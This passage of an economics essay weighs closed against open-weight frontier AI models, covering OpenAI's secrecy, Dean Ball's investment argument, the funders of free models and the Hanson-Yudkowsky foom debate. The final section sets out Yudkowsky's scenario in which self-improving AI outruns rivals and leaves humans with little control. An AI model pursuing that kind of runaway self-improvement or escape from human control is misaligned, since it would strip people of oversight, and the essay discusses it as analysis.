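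OpenAI's founders had already discussed exceptions to openness in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Three weeks before the launch, Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 Elon Musk, then co-chair with Altman, forwarded a message from someone who thought open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was thinking of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

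Sutskever still thought sharing was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Google and Facebook could pay more, and Musk admitted in his draft of the launch statement that OpenAI's pay was low by comparison. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had told Musk that the announcement needed to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. So OpenAI benefited from publishing by attracting staff instead of earning money. OpenAI (2024) later quoted Sutskever's email against Musk in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, but the post's main text ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

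The need for money changed OpenAI's position. OpenAI says its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, so they decided to set up a for-profit company. OpenAI wrote this account during its legal fight with Musk and had reason to make the change look unavoidable. But Musk had written in December 2018 that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

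In public, OpenAI continued to cite safety as its reason for secrecy. In its Charter of April 2018, it listed published research among the "public goods" it would provide, but predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Chatham House quotes a company statement from February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". The company now aimed to share access to its models safely.

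A month later OpenAI published a 98-page report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever had predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become closed for safety's sake, but he told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI didn't want rivals to replicate the model quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm.

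I expect the commercial and safety motives for secrecy to lead to different behaviour over time. A company can publish a commercial secret once its rivals have caught up, but a dangerous method may stay dangerous. Scientific American notes that OpenAI now offers some open-weight models and keeps its most capable ones closed, which fits either motive.

### Dean Ball's argument

The best-known recent version of the case for exclusive control comes from Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures, and FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his start date as 6 July. He made the argument in two pieces, an essay in late June and a post on X on 17 July, just after the launch of Kimi K3. Together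 they run as follows:

1. A frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and its developer earns back a significant part of that in the few months after release.
2. After those months competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.
3. A free model that quickly matches the leader brings that moment forward.
4. Investors who see this coming expect less from the next training run, so they spend less on it.

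The first two steps come from the June essay, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Ball was objecting there to government delays in the release of new American models, which shorten the same few months at the start, and not to open models. The July post added open models. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) quotes Ball as calling them "inherently decelerationist" and writing that they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending). Ball thought that only governments might be left to pay for frontier models, an outcome he called "full AI communism".

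Capital spending covers both data centres and training runs, but the case for exclusive control is weaker for data centres because their owners can also rent them out to run open models. A developer can recover the cost of training a closed model only through that model or its successors.

When critics pressed him, Ball distinguished how fast people adopt AI from how fast the best models improve. According to Chizhik, he said that open models speed up adoption about as much as closed ones do, but still held that open models slow progress at the frontier. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration. The two disagree about what to value, and Ball could accept Chilson's point without giving up his own.

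Commenting on Ball's new job, Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared him to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. Ball had been friendlier to open models before. In November 2024 he and Keegan McBride wrote *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* for Just Security. In *On Civilizational Triumph*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that America had gained great power by giving software away, because the rest of the world then worked with American tools and licences. He warned that banning open models at the frontier would leave the technology to the largest corporations, and that closed laboratories might profit from persuading people to support a ban. But he accepted that frontier models might one day be too dangerous to release.

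But he was worried about investment before he joined OpenAI. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation from early 2026, he called open weights an "insurance policy" against government control of AI. He also said that a world in which models become commodities, differing in little but price, would be "really bleak". Nathan Lambert, who builds open models for a living, had just said that AI would not be sustainable if everything were open.

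In the same conversation, Ball made a prediction that is a difficulty for the argument he made later, in July, which depends on open models staying close behind. He expected the American laboratories to pull well ahead of open models over the next five years because of their computing power, their data and their use of AI in their own research. If he was right, free models would take little of the laboratories' income.

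### What a shorter lead costs

Some made-up figures show how much depends on the length of the lead. A model costs K = $5 billion to train. While it leads, it earns π = $1 billion a month in gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers. If it leads for L months and earns nothing after that, the developer ends up with

πL − K.

A nine-month lead brings in $9 billion and leaves $4 billion after the training cost. A three-month lead brings in $3 billion, so the developer loses $2 billion. The developer breaks even with a five-month lead. If rivals still catch up on the same date, each week of government delay costs the developer about $230 million.

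Models usually go on earning something after they lose the lead. Let r be the monthly profit during that period and M the number of months it lasts. The training run then pays for itself if

πL + rM ≥ K, or r ≥ (K − πL) / M.

| Lead | Earned while leading | Still to recover | r needed over 9 more months | r needed over 21 more months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | $9 billion | nothing | 0 | 0 |
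| 4 months | $4 billion | $1 billion | $111 million | $48 million |
| 3 months | $3 billion | $2 billion | $222 million | $95 million |
| 1 month | $1 billion | $4 billion | $444 million | $190 million |

With a three-month lead and nine more months of sales, the developer needs to keep 22% of its peak monthly profit. With twenty-one more months, it needs less than 10%. Ball wrote in June that margins "compress" after the lead ends, so he presumably expects some profit to remain. Manufacturers in the surveys got a lot of protection from their sales staff, service and factories, and an AI developer may likewise keep earning from customers who rely on its software, support or computing capacity.

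Open models may reduce r more than they reduce L. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also overtake one another, so a lead can end before any open model arrives. But a closed rival must recover its own training costs and would prefer to keep prices up. Once a model's weights are free, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. K3's licence limits this competition a little, because larger companies that sell access need an agreement with Moonshot.

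A short lead wouldn't end investment either. If r is zero, the most a developer can afford to spend on training is πL, so cutting the lead from nine months to three lowers that maximum from $9 billion to $3 billion. Developers would still train new models, but they would train smaller ones or release them less often. That outcome fits Ball's word "decelerationist" better than his picture of governments as the only buyers.

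The example favors the developer by assuming that the training run succeeds. If three companies each spend $5 billion and only one of them earns anything, the winner has to make $15 billion for investors as a group to break even, which would take a fifteen-month lead. Schumpeter's large prizes make up for the losses of those who fail, so a winner's profit can look excessive when it only just covers the losers' costs.

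But the formula ignores what a developer could earn without training a new model, and Arrow's point about monopolists weakens Ball's argument here. Suppose that without free models, the developer's existing model would earn $600 million a month for nine months, or $5.4 billion. A new model would instead earn $9 billion over the same period. The gain is only $3.6 billion, so a $5 billion training run isn't worth it. Now suppose free models eliminate the old model's profit and also cut the new model's lead to six months. The new model then adds $6 billion, so the run is worth doing. Free models can therefore push a comfortable leader to invest, as long as they leave it enough time to profit from the next model.

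### Stout's reply

In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the lawyer Kristian Stout argues that Ball can't consistently claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will remove the investment needed to reach it. If customers keep paying for frontier models, free substitutes do little harm. If customers switch, they have decided that the frontier model isn't worth the extra price, which is how competition is meant to work.

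Stout's historical example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it. Microsoft and Apple still kept investing in their own systems, which is some evidence against Ball. The comparison with frontier AI is limited, though, because the first version of Linux didn't require a $5 billion investment.

He also borrows a point from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that buyers care about the cost of finishing a task, because tokens from different models aren't interchangeable. A closed developer can keep customers by finishing the job with fewer tokens. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, likewise expects the frontier laboratories to be fine. Ball's own post lends this some support by observing that K3 uses a lot of tokens and might not be cheap in practice.

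Stout is right that a free model doesn't make a better one worthless. But the contradiction disappears once we consider how long a lead lasts. In the example above, the leading model is worth $1 billion a month whether its lead lasts nine months or three. Leading can therefore be very valuable at every moment and still be unprofitable, if no company leads long enough to recover its costs.

Customers who stay may also pay less. Suppose a customer gets $100 of value from a frontier model and $40 from a free one, leaving aside the cost of running either. The frontier developer can charge up to $60. If the free model improves to be worth $80, the developer can charge at most $20. The customer still buys the frontier model, so by Stout's test the free model has done little harm, but the developer has lost two-thirds of its revenue from that customer.

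### When the benefits go to people who don't pay

Stout's answer about customers who switch has a larger gap. Customers decide whether a frontier model is worth its price to them, without counting what the training run is worth to everyone else.

A training run might cost $5 billion and bring in $3 billion from customers before a free model catches up. If other developers then learned from its methods and outputs, their users might gain another $6 billion. The run would produce $9 billion of benefits, but the developer could collect only $3 billion, so it wouldn't go ahead. Society would lose $4 billion even though every customer had chosen sensibly. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimate that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. This suggests that such cases are common, although their data cover American firms in general.

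People who use free models would lose out too. If followers learn partly by distilling from the leader, fewer frontier training runs today mean weaker free models next year. A customer who switches to a free model to save money has no reason to consider this.

Large spillovers don't by themselves justify exclusive control. Keeping rivals out for longer might raise the developer's income from $3 billion to $5 billion, enough for the run to go ahead, but it would delay or destroy part of the $6 billion that others stood to gain. If a government paid $2 billion towards the run and let the copying continue, society would keep all $9 billion. Arrow preferred public money for this reason. But the government would have to know which runs deserved the money, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

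Frontier developers also benefit from spillovers. Moonshot published the designs behind K3, and its American rivals can use them. If published research let a developer train the same model for $3 billion instead of $5 billion, a three-month lead would be long enough to recover the cost. A 40% saving is plausible because Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from one model to the next, but the American laboratories may already have equivalent methods.

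Ball's distinction between adoption and development leaves out this benefit, because cheaper training speeds up development. Most of the savings would come from papers and code, while the pressure on prices comes from free weights. Someone could therefore accept Ball's argument about weights and still want developers to publish their methods, at least where the savings on training outweigh how much publication helps rivals catch up.

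## Who pays for models that are given away

Ball thought that governments might end up as the only buyers of frontier models, and that some people wanted this. In his full post, which onusoz (2026) copied and answered, he described "full AI communism" as a world where the state supplies AI as "digital public infrastructure" instead of companies selling it. He wrote that China was proposing this. He also recalled that, while he was in government, many self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre with a budget in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups would train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

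Stout replied that a public good doesn't need a public supplier, since private companies and individuals supply open-source software. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, agree about software. They write that what looks like a gift economy often rests on sponsorships, salaries and subsidies. But they think this arrangement is breaking down for the largest AI models, which cost far more to train and run. The companies that release such models today have quite different reasons for paying, some more durable than others.

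### Cheap models sell chips

Models and computing are complements, so when models get cheaper, people want more computing to run them. A company that sells computing may therefore gain by making models free, a strategy Stout calls commoditizing a complement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers pay $2 for a unit of AI work. Half goes to whoever supplies the computing and half to the developer of a closed model. At that price they buy 10 billion units a year. A free model of similar quality cuts the price to $1, and demand doubles. A cloud company with 30% of the computing market makes 40 cents of profit on each unit it serves, so its annual profit rises from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. If it spends $800 million a year building the free model, it still earns $400 million a year more than before.

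More generally, the gift pays if

s × m × ΔQ > K,

where s is the company's share of the computing market, m its profit per unit, ΔQ the extra demand and K the cost of the model. Here m × ΔQ is $4 billion, so a company needs more than 20% of the market to justify spending $800 million. Its competitors gain too, without paying anything. And if the model cost $5 billion, like the frontier training run in the earlier example, even a company with the whole market would lose money on it.

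This calculation leaves out the closed developers, who also buy computing. Suppose they had been spending half of their $10 billion in fees on computing for research and training, and the cloud company made $600 million in profit from its share of that spending. If the free model eliminates those fees, the cloud company's $400 million gain becomes a $200 million loss. So a company that sells computing wants a free model good enough to attract new customers without ruining its biggest existing ones.

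### Nvidia and Amazon

Nvidia fits the theory best, because it earns money whichever cloud company runs the model. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* suggests Nvidia may be the only company that can afford to give models away, since it earns the money back on AI systems. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia plans to invest $26 billion over five years in open-weight models. That figure may overstate its spending on open models, because it appears to consist of commitments to rent cloud computing, which Nvidia can also use for other work.

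Nvidia also has a chip business to defend. Chinese companies have lately built the most capable open-weight models, and they are developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips and to Cuda, the software programmers use to run them. DeepSeek has reportedly trained a model entirely on Huawei chips. If the best free models ran best on Huawei's chips, Nvidia could lose customers outside China. The Decoder points out that people who use Nvidia's Nemotron models stay within the company's ecosystem. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep learning research, put it more gently: "It's in our interest to make the ecosystem diverse and strong everywhere."

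This motive also applies to training data and recipes. Nvidia published both with its Nemotron 3 Super model, and anyone who uses them to train another model needs chips. According to *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命* (杨, 2026), Kari Briski, a vice-president at Nvidia, compared the open models to CUDA-X, the company's family of software libraries. She also said that the company CodeRabbit had adapted a Nemotron model for $100.

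Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, as Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. Amazon rents out computing and optimised Ergo for Trainium, the chips it designs itself. Anyone can download Ergo, but the advertised speeds depend on Amazon's setup.

The licence also reduces the free-riding in the example above. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a company that sells Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon once the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates passes $20 million in any twelve months. K3's licence has a similar threshold, so large cloud companies such as Google have to negotiate before they can sell access to either model.

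Amazon (2026) published unusually detailed comparisons of Ergo with other models. The first two columns of scores below come from Amazon's private tests, whose tasks it kept out of Ergo's training data. DeepSWE is a public coding benchmark.

| Model | Weights | Amazon's software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks | DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
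| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 80.8 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 78.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, older) | Closed | 55.3 | 7.3 | 69.2 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open | 28.1 | 1.2 | 56.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Open | 4.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 |

The best open models look equal to the closed ones on the public benchmark but are well behind on the private tests, especially on very long tasks. Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, which if anything should help Ergo, so Ergo's second-tier place is believable. Nvidia's very low scores are for coding only, and Nemotron 3 Ultra comes much closer to the others on an office-work benchmark in the same announcement. Still, Nvidia hasn't yet produced a leading open model despite its large budget for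 them.

Amazon has much more money at stake in closed developers. It announced that its cloud agreement with OpenAI, originally worth $38 billion, is growing by $100 billion over eight years. The increase averages $12.5 billion a year, more than twice the yearly rate of Nvidia's reported plan. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes Ron Diamant, an Amazon vice-president, saying that Amazon's engineers use Claude for some work and Ergo where time and cost matter most. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI models and chips, promising at the launch to optimise partners' models for its newest chip too. Amazon profits most from Ergo if it brings in work that customers would otherwise have given to Moonshot's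 models or not bought at all.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns its money from advertising. Its applications are the complement to its models, and if models are cheap for everyone, no supplier can charge Meta a high price for the ones its products need. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business.

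People came to depend on those releases. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 one of the smaller Llama models had 6 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, had 900,000, and an Olmo model had 29,000. Tan and colleagues warned that Meta could stop releasing models or tighten the licence at any time.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta launched a new family of models in April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*). In Interconnects that July, Lambert listed the leading models and marked Moonshot's and Zhipu's as open-weight, but not Meta's. By then Meta had begun offering developers access to Muse models through its own service. Once a company sells access to its models, a free copy of its best one competes with its own product, so the reason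 Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for releasing models openly no longer applies.

Meta has released the weights of two Muse models, according to AiSeek's report on the second release (2026). The first, Glimmer, has 30 billion weights. The second, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion and came out on 15 October with Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta explained that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but according to AiSeek, it ranked Muse Spark Open below Muse Wonder, which had come out three days earlier. The licence lets many developers, but not all, use Muse Spark Open for free.

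Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have no obligation to release another model, whereas a court decree obliged Bell to license its patents. Developers who built on Llama can keep the copies they have, although Tan and colleagues point out that the licence is explicitly revocable. But if Meta stops releasing models openly, those developers won't get the next version, and the field moves so fast that an old model loses much of its value within a year. A hospital that chose open weights to avoid depending on one supplier still depends on somebody to keep improving them. It is better protected when several companies with different businesses are releasing models, as they were in late 2026, than when Meta was nearly the only large American company doing so.

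### Why Chinese developers publish

Moonshot has no advertising or chip business to protect. Lambert, who has visited several of the Chinese labs, thinks most of them want to build the best model they can, just as OpenAI and Anthropic do. He sees their open releases as a practical way for a little-known company in Beijing to get the users, attention and feedback it needed, especially from developers around San Francisco. Ball similarly thought the companies published their models partly out of conviction and partly because they were behind, and few people would pay for a Chinese model that wasn't at the frontier.

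A developer that is short of computing power loses even less revenue by publishing its model. If it has enough chips to serve one million customers and ten million want the model, it gives up little by letting other companies serve the other nine million. Scientific American makes this point about K3, which could spread far beyond Moonshot's data centres. Ball called China's open strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls", since those controls are one reason Chinese companies are short of chips.

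Others see a government plan. State of the Future's *The Once and Future Kimi* calls the release of K3 "CCP-sanctioned commoditisation". The theory is that if China can't win outright at the frontier, its next-best outcome is for the world to use free Chinese models instead of American ones. The newsletter's main argument is that nothing strategic comes out of China by accident.

The order of events fits Lambert's account better. Chinese companies had been releasing weights for years before Xi's speech of 17 July 2026, and Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. The government seems to have adopted a practice that companies had started for their own reasons. Xi's endorsement may still matter in future. The weekend after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. It had previously offered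 its largest models only through its own cloud service. Alibaba may have been following Xi, or just keeping up with Moonshot.

This history also weakens Ball's use of China as a preview of AI communism. By his own account, the Chinese companies publish their models because they are behind and partly because they believe in it, and the government tolerates this mostly because it doesn't grasp how important AI is. He is describing companies in a weak position looking for customers, which doesn't require a state that pays for everyone's models. He may still be right about what Xi would like to build eventually.

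### The dumping charge

Ball listed "aggressive exports" among the government's motives, and some American officials treat free Chinese models as unfair trade. Trade lawyers call it dumping when a company sells abroad at less than the home price, or below cost, and damages an industry in the importing country. Stout thinks a dumping charge makes little sense for open models. A company that sells at a loss to destroy competitors must later raise prices to recover the money, and he can't see how a lab could do that after giving its weights away.

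*Kimi K3 Might Have Just Started a Crash of the US Economy*, by the security writer Daniel Miessler, argues that the free models are bait and that China will stop releasing them once it has beaten its rivals. The weights already released would limit what it could charge at first. In the earlier example, it could charge at most $20 for a model worth $100, because users could have one worth $80 for free. If later models were worth $300, the limit would rise to $220. China could therefore recoup its loss in principle, provided that rivals stayed out of the market for several years. That is hard to imagine while Google, Amazon and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses.

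Stout's objection has two weaknesses. First, American antitrust law on predatory pricing requires proof that the seller can recoup its losses, but an anti-dumping case depends on the price and the injury, so a complaint could succeed without that proof. (It would face other problems, because K3 is free in China too and no shipment crosses a border where customs officers could charge a duty.) Second, a government might accept a permanent loss. Lambert thinks Chinese economic planners want adoption first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels, and those profits could come from chips or services instead of models. That would be the same complement strategy that American companies follow.

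### Public money

Tan and colleagues want governments to pay. They argue that weights are useless to most people without chips to run them, engineers to adapt them and somebody to keep the service going. Companies supply these things on terms the companies can change. Tan and colleagues use "public AI" to mean public funding for running and adapting models as well as training them, access for groups outside the big companies, and control by institutions that answer to the public, which could include universities and non-profits. They want public AI to exist alongside private laboratories and to still be there if Meta stops giving models away.

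Versions of this already exist. France's national research centre supported BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer. Sweden's GPT-SW3 began because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. The most complete example is the Swiss model Apertus, from the consortium that Mozilla praised. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, and the training text covered more than a thousand languages.

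Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A modern chip sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job needs around 4.4 million chip-hours, or $13 million at a rental price of $3 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that. OpenAI's expanded contract with Amazon averages nearly a thousand times that $13 million each year, although it covers serving customers as well as training.

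Running such a model for the public would cost a government much more than training it. Suppose ten million people each sent a public service 100,000 tokens a day and got 10,000 back. At Amazon's prices for Ergo, $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, each person would cost 13 cents a day and the whole service about $475 million a year. The weights are nonrival, but running them takes computing power that others can't use at the same time, so a government that couldn't pay for everyone's use would have to ration it. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that publicly funded computing would benefit Meta and similar companies by making their applications cheaper to run. Nvidia would benefit too, because it would sell many of the chips.

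Critics of public AI expect governments to be slow and open to capture by political or commercial interests. Tan and colleagues answer that public bodies produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These projects succeeded, but they don't show that governments can deliver quickly. GPS took more than twenty years to become fully operational, and Hubble went into orbit with a flawed mirror. A country that needs two years to buy a supercomputer will train its model on old chips, and newer models will be available by the time it is released.

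The risk of political control depends on what the government releases. If it only runs a service, officials can decide who uses it and what it will answer. If it also releases the weights, a university or a newspaper can run its own copy, and the government has less control over the model than OpenAI has over a closed one. Officials would still choose what goes into the next model. Tan and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as evidence that international bodies can resist capture, and they favour an "Airbus for AI" shared among many countries.

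Demand is harder to establish. Olmo's 29,000 monthly downloads were under half a per cent of Llama's, although researchers value Olmo for reasons that downloads don't measure. A public model made to fill a gap, such as commercial models' weak Swedish, also loses much of its purpose once commercial models close that gap, as they largely have. The clearest uses for public money are those where companies have little to sell, namely minority languages, fully documented models for science, and computing for academics. Konwinski's proposed research commons is one such use, though he accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

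### Who would give away the best model?

None of these funders has a strong reason to pay for a free model that leads the world. Nvidia could probably afford one, but it would be competing with the closed developers who buy its chips. Amazon is in the same position, with even more invested in those developers. A cheaper model that is good enough for ordinary work would bring both companies most of the extra demand for computing. Lambert thinks catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, which makes second place a sensible target for a company that gives its model away.

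Meta has already shown its preference by releasing one model and keeping a better one. Moonshot has come closest to giving away a frontier model and might do so again to win users, but its commercial reasons for publishing are strongest while it is behind. If it took a clear lead and had enough chips to serve its customers, they would pay for access, and it would have the same reason as OpenAI to keep the weights private. Xi's endorsement would then be its only reason to release them.

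A rich government could pay for a frontier run, since the low end of the budget that Ball's lobbyists wanted is about what OpenAI has newly committed to spend with Amazon in an average ten months. Existing public projects are hundreds of times smaller, and their supporters mostly want dependable access rather than to lead the field. So Stout is right about the free models of 2026, which private companies mostly paid for. Ball's prediction concerns a future in which closed developers can no longer raise the money to stay ahead. The companies now paying for free models would then have to spend far more, and a government might be the only funder willing to spend that much without a product to sell.

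## Two forecasts: ideas spread, or a few developers keep them

A company with a clear lead in AI will probably keep its best model private, but that won't give it much power if rivals soon work out the same ideas. Some people expect new ideas to spread so quickly that nobody stays far ahead, while others expect a few developers, or even one, to end up in control.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts from late 2008 that appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it outpaces the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about whether an innovator does better by trading ideas or by keeping them, though they weren't thinking of today's language models.

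### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before most people had heard of them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have saved it. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few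 big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Engelbart never set out to take over the world, and one failure can't establish a rule. But Hanson had already made a more general argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), that futurists underrated how much each part of the economy depends on the rest. In his view, innovators everywhere rely on advances made elsewhere, so a group that cuts itself off loses far more than it protects. He still held this view years later, writing that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy" (quoted in a critic's reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*).

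To see the advantage of trading, suppose that ten developers each make ten improvements a year, and that no two of them find the same one. After a year, a developer working alone has ten. If six developers trade with one another, each of them has sixty. A developer who worked alone and made twice as many improvements as the others would still have only twenty.

A commenter on Hanson's blog post *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"* (Hanson, 2008) pointed out that companies like Google take ideas from everyone else without giving all of their own back, which this argument overlooks. In the example, if the six developers publish their improvements, a seventh that publishes nothing has seventy improvements. The six must share only with one another to stay ahead of the seventh. If they publish and the seventh's secrets leak, all seven have the same improvements. Moonshot is in the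 position of the six because its closed rivals can read its published designs.

Keeping ideas secret gives a developer little advantage when many groups contribute to progress, but a large one when that developer makes most of the progress itself. If it makes a share s of all the progress in its field, and its rivals share everything else, it advances 1/(1 − s) times as fast as they do. A developer responsible for 1% of progress advances about 1% faster than its rivals, one responsible for 20% advances 25% faster, and one responsible for half advances twice as fast.

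Hanson expected leaks to limit this. He listed them among the things that keep the best competitor close to the others, because rivals copy what leaks out. He also thought leaks had become more common over human history, and that this was the main reason the inventors of farming and industry didn't wipe out their competitors as completely as some earlier winners had.

Hanson also expected common standards to help. New technologies tend to start with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on one. Once most products share a design, an improvement to one also fits the others. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least replaceable features, from its content, the many small parts that people can add or swap. If AI developers shared an architecture and competed mainly on content, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far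 ahead of the others.

Hanson accepted that a run of deep architectural insights would change this. He imagined twenty, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping its owner find the next. Together they would make the system about a million (2²⁰) times as effective. He thought even that was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world, and he saw no sign of such a run in AI research.

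### Being first without a monopoly

Hanson's forecast depends on people continuing to pay for research while others copy the results. In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2008), the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine explained why they might. They argued that ideas do not spill over to everyone for free, contrary to the common assumption. An idea is useful only when a product contains it or a person understands it, and copying the product or teaching another person takes time. While copies are scarce, whoever has the first ones can charge for them.

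Suppose, with invented numbers, that any firm that knows a new method can teach it to one other firm a year. In the first year, only the inventor has the method and earns $60 million. In the second year, two firms have it and earn $25 million each. In the third, four firms earn $10 million each, and after that competition removes the profit.

A firm that learns the method at the end of the first year will earn $25 million in the second year and $10 million in the third, and it can charge another firm $10 million for lessons, so it would pay up to $45 million to learn. The inventor collects that $45 million, plus $60 million from the first year and another $45 million from its own later sales and teaching. The total is $150 million, so the method is worth inventing without a patent if inventing it costs less than that.

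Boldrin and Levine admitted that such a market can fail in one way. Nobody can make half an invention, so if the research costs more than the early copies bring in, it won't happen. But they argued that monopoly could be worse when new ideas build on old ones, since each owner can then hold up the next inventor.

Boldrin and Levine's theory fits some kinds of AI knowledge better than others. Engineers need months to learn how to run a large training project, and an employer has to pay for people who already know how. But anyone with a fast connection can copy K3's weights in an afternoon. A frontier training run is also the kind of large, all-or-nothing expense that worried Boldrin and Levine.

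In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways a firm can still benefit from research when its ideas are public. Firms that do their own research are better at understanding other people's. Researchers like to build a reputation, so a firm that lets them publish can hire better ones, as OpenAI did in its early years. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the technique.

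### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky largely agreed with Hanson about Engelbart. A small team gets nearly all its progress from outside. If the team produces 1% of the progress it uses, a tool that makes its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

He thought AI could raise that 1%. An AI that does research on AI needs less from other people, so more of each improvement goes into finding the next one. If the project made 80% of the progress it used, the same 50% improvement would speed it up by 40%. Close races then become unstable. Yudkowsky imagined several groups with digital researchers that run 10,000 times as fast as human ones. If one group finds an improvement fifty minutes before the others, its researchers get almost a year's work done in that time, which is enough to find several more.

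Yudkowsky also doubted that rivals could use the improvements. If two AIs learn about apples separately, they store what they learn in different forms, so neither can simply copy the other's knowledge. Programmers in 2008 sometimes started from a standard collection of examples, but nobody bought already learned knowledge to add to a new system, because it was easier to let each system learn from scratch. He expected changes to an AI's code to be just as hard to pass on. He accepted that AIs built on the same design might trade, and that a few general algorithms might be useful to everyone, but he noted that very few algorithms had ever spread widely.

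Hanson replied that AI researchers built incompatible systems because they cared more about writing papers than making products, and that commercial developers had much better reasons to follow standards. He therefore saw the incompatibility as an early stage, while Yudkowsky saw it as a lasting barrier.

Yudkowsky had another argument that didn't depend on the barrier. Even if AIs traded all their improvements and no single AI got ahead, people still couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology. Ideas could then be common property among AIs while people had very little control over anything. So even if Hanson is right that developers will stay level with one another, everyone else may not keep up.

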